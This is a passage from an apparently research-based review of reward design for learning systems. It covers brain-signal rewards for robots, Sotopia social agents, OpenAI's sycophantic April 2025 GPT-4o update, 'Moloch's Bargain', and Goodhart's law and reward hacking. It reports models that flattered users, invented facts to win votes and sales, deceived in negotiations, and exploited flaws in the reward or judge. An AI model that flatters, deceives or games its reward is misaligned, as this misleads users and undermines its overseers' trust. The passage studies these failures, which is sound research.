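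A second study by two of the same researchers varied how much the brain signal counted. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used

r = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error and α is the weight of the brain signal. An undecided decoder, with p at 0.5, adds nothing.

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
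|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At the highest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions and the lowest success rate. The researchers think it became too cautious, because an arm can avoid apparent mistakes without finishing the task. Results varied widely at every weight, so the best weight is uncertain. In the earlier study, which used a slightly different formula, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best.

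### Predicting a driver's brain response

A robot can also learn from a predicted brain signal. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They looked for the P3, a voltage peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. They then trained a network to predict from images of the road whether a strong response would follow, and it was right 82% of the time.

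A self-driving car in simulation lost up to 1 point per step, with a larger penalty when the predicted probability of a strong response was higher. Because the response was predicted, nobody had to wear electrodes while the car learned. The car also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 point for standing still, and earned points for keeping a suitable distance.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
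|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 | 45 |
| Reward learned from people's choices between videos | 66 | 49 |
| Reward with predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The scores, out of 100, combine the distance completed with a deduction for collisions. For the second method, three people compared 2,000 pairs of clips, which took about ten hours. The advantage over this method is uncertain, because Zhuang and colleagues trained only five cars with each method and the braking scores had standard deviations of 31 and 39.

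The improvement over standard reinforcement learning is much larger, but the brain data may not explain it. A network that predicts when drivers will respond strongly to a braking car may just have learned to recognise a braking car. The researchers could test this by training a network to recognise sudden braking without any EEG and using its output as the penalty.

### Learning from blood flow

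Near-infrared recordings of brain activity are slower. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used them in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* to record 25 people as they watched or steered agents in three simulated tasks. Decoders distinguished good from bad behaviour with an average F1 score of 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50. The F1 score combines the share of cases a decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For people whose data was not used in training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.54.

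A follow-up by Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to help a simulated robot learn to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. Adding the decoder's output to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to adjust the robot's estimates of future reward made learning faster, but only early in training. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, which suggests that the gains came from the information in that output.

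But that information may not have been the participants' opinion, because the researchers had trained the decoder to predict how close the robot's actions were to those of near-optimal policies. They acknowledge that people may have judged the actions differently. A designer who already has near-optimal policies could train the robot from those directly. The method would be more useful for tasks without such policies, but then the decoder's training labels would have to come from somewhere else.

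Consent can cover the use of a recording as well as the recording itself. In the 2025 study, the researchers excluded two people because of technical problems or because they had not agreed to the release of their neural data. Volunteers in the cursor, gesture and driving experiments gave written consent. In 2017, Kim and colleagues considered it an advantage that a person's brain can evaluate a robot without the person necessarily being aware of it. This also means people cannot choose which reactions to share, as they can when giving a rating.

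### Mistake, surprise or dislike

An error-related potential could mean that the robot made a mistake, that its action surprised the observer, or that the observer disliked the action. In most experiments, all three occur together. For example, a robot arm that moves away from the target has made a mistake, and the observer probably neither expected nor wanted the movement.

Iturrate and colleagues have some evidence that their decoder did not just detect rare events. Errors were rare in its training data but common at the start of each run, when the device moved at random. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same throughout. The volunteers may still have been surprised each time the device moved the wrong way, even when this happened often.

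Other evidence suggests that surprise matters. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* describes the error-related potential as a response to an unexpected stimulus. In the driving experiment, the P3 followed sudden braking by the car in front, not a mistake by the participant. In an experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues review, people preferred the robot arm whose movements were easier to predict, and that arm also evoked weaker error-related potentials.

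There is much less evidence about detecting dislike. Kim and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a robot could learn to fit windscreens better from a car worker's brain signals, even when the worker could not identify a specific wrong movement. But in their experiment every gesture had one correct response, so the decoder never had to detect dislike of a correct action.

The three meanings come apart more easily in conversation:

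| What the robot says | Mistake | Surprise | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke that the listener enjoys | No | Yes | No |
| A true but tactless remark, typical of the robot | No | No | Yes |
| A falsehood that the listener believes | Yes | No | No |

An error-related potential in a person's brain signals can help a robot detect when it has misunderstood a gesture. A robot companion must also learn what the person likes, which user ratings measure more directly. If the robot gives advice, even a perfect measure of dislike would miss false statements that the listener believes.

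All 13 experiments in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues took place in laboratories. The closest to a social task was a game in which a humanoid robot chose one of three objects and a person used the robot's gaze to guess which one. Error-related potentials helped the two adapt to each other, and correct guesses rose from 33% to 70–90% within 10 to 40 rounds. But each round had a correct answer, so the signal only had to show that the guess was wrong.

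Researchers could test whether a decoder detects dislike rather than surprise by having a robot make welcome and unwelcome remarks that are equally unexpected, then asking people which ones they liked. If the decoder responded equally to both kinds, a robot trained on its output would learn to be predictable, whether or not people enjoyed its company.

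## Language models rewarded for social success

Designers of language models can collect judgments of a conversation directly, as words or clicks, instead of inferring from brain signals how it went. They have trained models to earn approval from users, votes from an audience that compares two messages, and high scores from another language model that reads the transcript. These judgments are easy enough to collect by the thousand, but each scorer lacks some of the information needed to tell whether a conversation did any good.

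### Private goals and seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting in which two agents play characters who want different things. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The seller aims to get $90, the buyer aims to pay $80, and neither knows the other's goal. There are 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality and a secret. Friends know everything about each other except their secrets, while strangers know nothing. The agents alternate for at most 20 turns, and can speak, gesture, act or leave on each turn.

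A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate the same 200 conversations. The last column shows how closely GPT-4's scores followed the human scores when language models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
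| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the two characters ended on better or worse terms | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke laws or norms | 0.33 |
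| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away its secret | 0.22 |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, so its maximum is 40 ÷ 7, or about 5.7. GPT-4's scores were a reasonable substitute for people's on goal completion but a poor one on secrets. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often gave the higher score.

These correlations come from models that had not been trained to score well with the judge. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to imitate the conversations that GPT-4 rated highest for goal completion. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10 and gave an agent running on GPT-4 5.89. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 agent by 0.64.

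### Credit for a single utterance

Like a lap time, a score for a whole conversation doesn't show which moves helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, gave each utterance its own reward:

r = G × A

Here G is the conversation's score for goal completion, and A is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the utterance contributed. GPT-4o assigned A after reading the whole conversation, including the other character's replies.

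Suppose the buyer of the chair gets a G of 9. If the buyer brings the price down by mentioning a similar chair for sale nearby, that remark might have an A of 1 and earn 9 points. A polite question with an A of one third earns 3 points, and a greeting that has no effect earns none. In a conversation with a G of 3, the most useful remark earns only 3 points.

Yu and colleagues calculated similar rewards for relationship and knowledge. They rescaled each of the three rewards to between 0 and 1 and averaged them, so an utterance with 0.9 for the goal, 0.6 for the relationship and 0.3 for knowledge earns 0.6. A remark that only builds rapport can therefore earn a reward even if it doesn't advance the goal.

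These rewards depend on how the conversation ended, so they are unknown while it is still going on. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a network that predicts an utterance's reward from the conversation up to that point. The policy was a model with 7 billion weights that had first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. At each point in a conversation, it wrote 16 possible replies, and training made the replies with higher predicted rewards more likely. A policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

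On the 14 hardest scenarios, reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone only when GPT-4o read the whole conversation before assigning credit. Imitation alone gave a goal score of 6.76. Reinforcement learning gave 7.81 when GPT-4o had read the whole conversation and 6.69 when it had not.

The researchers also tried simpler ways of assigning credit for the goal. Giving every utterance in a conversation the same credit lowered the score to 5.61, probably because such a reward gives almost no information about which reply to choose. Giving all the credit to the most important utterance produced a score of 6.64. Their own method scored 7.21 when it rewarded only the goal.

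Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the agent's goal score from 7.21 to 7.81, which is surprising because the goal then made up only a third of the reward. Yu and colleagues suggest that the other two dimensions help the conversation flow and make the reward model more robust.

But the result depends heavily on the exact mixture. Doubling the goal's weight lowered the goal score to 7.05, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30. These differences are as large as the improvements the paper reports, although the main text says the choice of weights has little effect. Part of the equal mixture's advantage may therefore be luck.

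### Other judges and people

An agent trained on GPT-4o's judgements might have learned what GPT-4o likes instead of how to deal with others. Yu and colleagues tested this by changing the judge. GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B all ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-4o, with the combined reward first, the goal-only reward second and imitation last. The researchers also changed the conversation partner, and the agent with the combined reward scored 0.17 to 1.48 points higher than the imitator with all five partners.

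The researchers conclude that the agent was not hacking its reward. The tests show that it had not adapted to the quirks of a single judge or partner, but different language models may have the same preferences. An obvious possibility is that they all prefer longer utterances, because the trained agents talked much more. The imitator averaged 37 words per utterance, while people playing the characters in the original Sotopia experiments used about 17.

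The human ratings are a better test. Annotators who did not know which agent was which rated 28 conversations for each training method.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score | Words per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 36 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 52 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 77 |

From the first row to the second, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.37 and human ratings by 0.39, so the human ratings confirmed the benefit of rewarding single utterances. From the second row to the third, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.60 and human ratings by only 0.09. With 28 conversations, the human ratings may have missed a modest improvement, but they show little sign of the large one in GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o and the annotators agreed more closely about which of the last agent's conversations had gone well, with a correlation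 of 0.87, but GPT-4o could still have rated all of them too generously.

The trained agent also matched or beat much larger models. With GPT-4o as its partner, it scored 7.17 on the hardest scenarios, while GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the same role. But another table in the paper gives 7.39 for what appears to be the same test, so the 0.20 difference could be chance.

The agent with the combined reward kept secrets less well than the imitator, averaging −0.61 for secrets across all 90 scenarios, compared with −0.09. The reward did not include secrets but did include trust, which revealing a secret can build. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent rewarded for the relationship alone scored −0.03. Longer utterances may also have given the agent more chances to reveal secrets. The size of the decline is uncertain because GPT-4's ratings for secrets matched people's ratings poorly.

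Yu and colleagues found no increase in toxic language and no loss of accuracy on moral questions, but neither test covers a buyer who invents a rival offer to get a lower price. They note that a misleading claim can help an agent succeed in a negotiation, and that current tests may not fully capture manipulation or deception.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Sotopia-RL chooses each reply for its own predicted reward. An agent trained this way has no direct reason to make a remark now that will pay off five turns later, except where the reward model has learned to anticipate the benefit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, instead trained agents to maximise the return over a complete conversation. The reward for each turn is

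R = 0.3 × process score

and the last turn also earns the score for the final outcome.

The process score covers six dimensions, including progress towards the goal, attention to the relationship and consistency with the character. For each dimension, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to the situation and checks whether the utterance meets them. Meeting two out of three earns 0.67. Rapport and coherence carry more weight at the start of the conversation, and the goal carries more in the middle. At the end, the weights balance a good conclusion with the relationship.

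Starting from the same 7-billion-weight model, SocialRL achieved 52.3% of its goals on average and Sotopia-RL achieved 48.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such training, achieved 69.0%. SocialRL also did better than Sotopia-RL on relationships. Language models judged all these conversations, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference between the two trained agents.

Two other papers from 2026 use different scores and judges. In *One Model, All Roles*, one model plays both characters, and GPT-5 scores each on all seven Sotopia dimensions, including secrets and social rules. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* supplements Sotopia's scores with a panel of three linguistics graduate students, who jointly chose the best outcomes.

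### Approval from ChatGPT's users

Users are harder to dismiss than a language model as judges, because the product is for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

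OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

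An added signal can do this even if the designers don't change the primary one. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so these numbers are made up. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with approval weighted at 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
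| Total with approval weighted at 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Training makes the candid answer more likely when the weight of approval is below 0.5. Above that, it makes the flattering answer more likely, even though the primary signal still rewards the candid one more.

It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an ablation, such as a test of the update without the thumbs signal.

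### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

The company also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. This was weak evidence of quality, because the tests relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If approval had pushed the model towards flattery, the flattery would look like an improvement in a test that measured approval.

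Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns, which nobody could quantify, against favourable user data and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Sony AI had faced a similar choice with GT Sophy, and gave weight to test drivers who found a policy unsporting.

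The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or false statements could now block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early and give feedback. The published changes do not include dropping the thumbs signal. Keeping it is reasonable if it mostly identifies bad answers, but that makes the new tests more important.

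A thumbs-up also comes too early to show whether advice worked. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Votes from a simulated audience

Sellers, politicians and influencers compete for approval, so a model that writes for them has to do better than a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win such contests. The title refers to competitive success at the expense of honesty and safety.

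Two language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each model had about 8 billion weights and was instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people, each of whom commented on the two messages and chose one.

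In the simpler training method, the model learned to reproduce the message most of the audience had chosen and the reasoning the model had written before that message. In the second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per setting. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

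Dishonesty was measured by giving GPT-4o each message with its source and asking it a yes-or-no question. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Setting and model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
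| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

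The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. In one example, the source article said a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. Llama's disinformation fell in the same setting, even though its posts became more popular, so training on audience reactions doesn't always make a model less accurate.

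The evidence from sales is weaker. El and Zou ran the misrepresentation question three times on the same untrained Llama pitches and got 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5%, so an increase to 2.6% is hard to distinguish from that variation. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but barely sold more, so its results do little to link misrepresentation to success in sales.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because two of its three comparisons combine results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is 6.3 percentage points above an even win rate, for Llama with the simpler training method. The deception figure is for Llama with text feedback, and the rise was 5.7% with the simpler method. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases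 in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

### What counted as deception

The questions put to GPT-4o were narrower than their names suggest. A message counted as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the source. This test catches an invented death toll, but also a correct figure the model had learned elsewhere, and it misses a false claim without a number. The populism question checked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely mean.

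For sales, GPT-4o checked whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trading. This is an odd test of whether the pitch itself misleads the customer. In one clearly misleading pitch that El and Zou report, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

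A hand check of GPT-4o's answers on 20 messages per question found F1 scores of about 0.9 for most questions. Twenty messages are too few to reveal an error rate of 1% or 2%, which would be as high as the rate of misrepresentation being measured. The increases are more informative than the absolute levels, provided that GPT-4o made similar mistakes on messages from before and after training.

Two later studies examine deception in competition more directly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain when neither side had all the information. Agents that were better at maximising their own gains also deceived more, including those trained by reinforcement learning with no reward for deception. Their wording stayed bland, but they made offers the other side would have done better to walk away from. A check for inflammatory or exaggerated language would have missed this, but a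 language model asked to look for deception could detect it.

More deception does not always bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for bids deceived in most cases even when their instructions did not mention deception. Agents given explicit permission to deceive did so more, but did not win more often. In longer exchanges, one group of strong models won 80% of contests without this permission and 66% with it. A reward for winning may therefore favour moderate deception over constant lying, and moderate deception would also be harder for a customer to notice.

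### Whether simulated people react like real ones

GPT-4o-mini simulated the customers using some unusual personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. A model trained on their choices might have learned which messages GPT-4o-mini tends to choose, regardless of persona. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may prefer messages that resemble its own style.

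El and Zou tested this objection by showing people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% for simulated customers. But the 925 choices came from only 38 people and covered only 49 products. Each person's tastes affect many of the choices, and a few unusually good pitches can too, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. They did not run the same test for elections or social media.

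They also replaced the personas with short demographic profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models still won more votes. Populism and misrepresentation increased again, by an average of 19% and 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. The amount of dishonesty a model learns therefore depends partly on its audience, even when the same language model simulates every audience member.

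Simulated users differ from people in other ways that matter for training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared users simulated by 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably than people did. An agent trained with such users would get little practice with vague or annoyed people, and might earn a good rating for a conversation that a person would have abandoned.

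Despite this, most training with simulated users relies on language models playing roles, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which studies how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with people. The objection is somewhat weaker when the real audience is also a program. If people let AI agents do their shopping, as El and Zou point out, a model trained on simulated customers has trained for the kind of customer it will meet. Its pitches could then sell well without persuading any person.

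### What each scorer lacks

| Measure | Who scores | Information the scorer has | Information the scorer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL's reward | GPT-4o, then a reward model that imitates it | The conversation and the character's goal | How a person in the conversation would have felt, and what happened afterwards |
| Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT | Users | The answer and their own situation | Errors they can't recognise, and the later effects of the advice |
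| Audience choice in *Moloch's Bargain* | 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini | Two competing messages | The source, and so which details the model invented |

A better scorer may still lack the information needed to detect false claims. A person who reads two pitches for a watch case gets no more information about its material than GPT-4o-mini does. People closely matched the simulated customers in El and Zou's human test, which may mean that an invented detail would persuade both. Real customers eventually receive the product and can return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that training on real reactions might reduce deception because people can use outside knowledge to penalise false claims.

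Users know whether an answer fits their circumstances, while a judge who reads transcripts has to guess. But users, unlike the judge, have a stake in being told they are right. Combining user and judge scores helps only if they are weighted so that the judge's score can outweigh the user's when an answer is flattering and wrong.

Designers can also penalise behaviour that the scorer overlooks. El and Zou propose using questions like theirs during training to detect and suppress dishonest messages, but warn that no single question covers every kind of dishonesty. A model that loses points for invented numbers can still invent a silicone watch case, just as GT Sophy learned to hit other cars in ways that its rules for judging fault did not cover.

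## Why a measure that tracks the goal can fail once it is optimised

A candidate can score highly because it serves the goal well or because the measure overrates it. An optimiser that receives only the score selects for both errors in the measure and real improvements. This is how training produced a boat that circled in a lagoon, and it may have helped to produce a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. The harm to the goal depends on how large the errors can get and which candidates they affect.

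### The best of a thousand candidates

The simplest model of a proxy is

M = G + X

where M is a candidate's proxy score, G is how well it serves the intended goal, and X is an error that has nothing to do with G. Suppose that G and X both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a candidate with proxy score m then has an expected goal of

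m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The formula becomes simpler if both scores are in standard deviations from the average:

expected goal = r × proxy score

The best of 1,000 candidates has a proxy score of 3.24 on average. If the correlation r between the proxy and the goal is 0.3, its expected goal score is 0.3 × 3.24, or about 0.97. Its expected error is about 3.09 standard deviations, so its high proxy score comes mostly from error.

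| Candidates | Best proxy score | Expected goal if r = 0.3 | Expected goal if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 4.38 |

When the measure has a correlation of 0.3 with the goal, choosing the top scorer from a million candidates instead of a thousand improves expected performance on the goal by only half a standard deviation. The top scorer among 1,000 also has about a 16% chance of serving the goal worse than the average candidate.

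But in this model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected goal value. A designer who hoped for 3.24 will get less, but the winner is still the best choice available. Optimisation becomes useless or harmful only when the errors have a different distribution or depend on the goal.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Financial returns are a common example.

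A made-up case shows the effect of rare, enormous errors. Suppose policies' true scores on the goal are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. A simulator measures these scores perfectly, except that one policy in 1,000 triggers a bug. The bug adds anything from hundreds to many thousands of points, regardless of how good the policy is.

| Candidates | Chance that none triggers the bug | Expected goal of the top scorer |
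|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

If any policy triggers the bug, the top scorer is the one with the largest bonus, and on average that policy is no better at the goal than one picked at random. More searching therefore helps at first, but the gain disappears once the search finds a policy that triggers the bug. A designer who examined 100 policies would probably find that the score matched the goal exactly.

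*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average across all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value instead grows without limit.

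Designers of language models often try to limit the effect of errors in the reward by penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The same formula measured how much a rock-paper-scissors player changed their mind, and here it is applied to the probabilities of different answers.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the starting model gives an answer worth more than t points with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 1/t increases the average reward by at least about one point. Its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013 if t is 1,000, and about 0.00003 if t is a million. With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of one point, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

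The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also found no clear sign of heavy tails in two openly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a chat model. A computer search found strings with higher scores, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points and result in a divergence of more than 13.

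Even a light-tailed error can make optimisation fail if the error depends on the goal. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad candidates but makes large, normally distributed errors about those within one standard deviation of the average. An extreme proxy score then almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a large positive error. The paper says that the expected goal falls to 0 in the limit. It approaches 1 instead, because candidates at the top of the middling range need the smallest errors to reach an extreme score, but it still cannot go any higher.

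### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording this observation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising the new version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

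The law covers several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four forms.

| Form | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its error | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall players who play badly |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches extreme cases in which the usual relationship no longer holds | The CoastRunners boat scored more by circling in the lagoon than it could have by racing |
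| Causal | The proxy goes with the goal but does not cause it | Showing two people the same film makes their brain activity more alike without making them a better team |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim games the proxy | Universities rejected their best applicants to look more selective |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to deal with, because a designer who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its scores. If one candidate scores 3 on a measure that has a correlation of 0.3 with the goal, its predicted value on the goal is 0.9. A candidate that scores 2 on a measure with a correlation of 0.6 has a predicted value of 1.2, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

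Discounting requires data on how the proxy relates to the goal. In the extremal form, this relationship changes outside the range of the data, so the designer has nothing to base the discount on. In the causal form, even a large, accurate set of observations can mislead, because the designer needs to know what happens when someone deliberately changes the proxy.

The length of a language model's answers could illustrate either the extremal or the causal problem. Gao and colleagues point out that longer answers may be better up to a point, beyond which extra length adds nothing, which would be the extremal problem. The problem would instead be causal if informative answers simply tend to be long, since padding an answer would then never have improved it. A designer could distinguish the two by lengthening some short answers without adding information and asking people to judge them.

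### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might want a proxy that is safe however hard it is optimised. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. A proxy is hackable if some policy A scores higher than another policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

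Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, this reversal can't happen, provided that the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't.

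The guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the optimiser can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same return and is therefore useless. They exclude the case where the true reward itself is the same for every policy. Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the order, but leaving out part of the goal is usually unsafe.

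A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Small changes in a policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward weight the frequencies in equivalent ways, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. This remains true if the optimiser considers only policies that are nearly the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. If the list of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists.

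The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that no optimiser would find. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on dishwashing and well on human welfare, but nobody expects a dishwashing robot to learn this. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it doesn't show that a particular optimiser will do harm.

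### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how designers choose proxies. A base policy represents the behaviour the designers had in mind or collected data from. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

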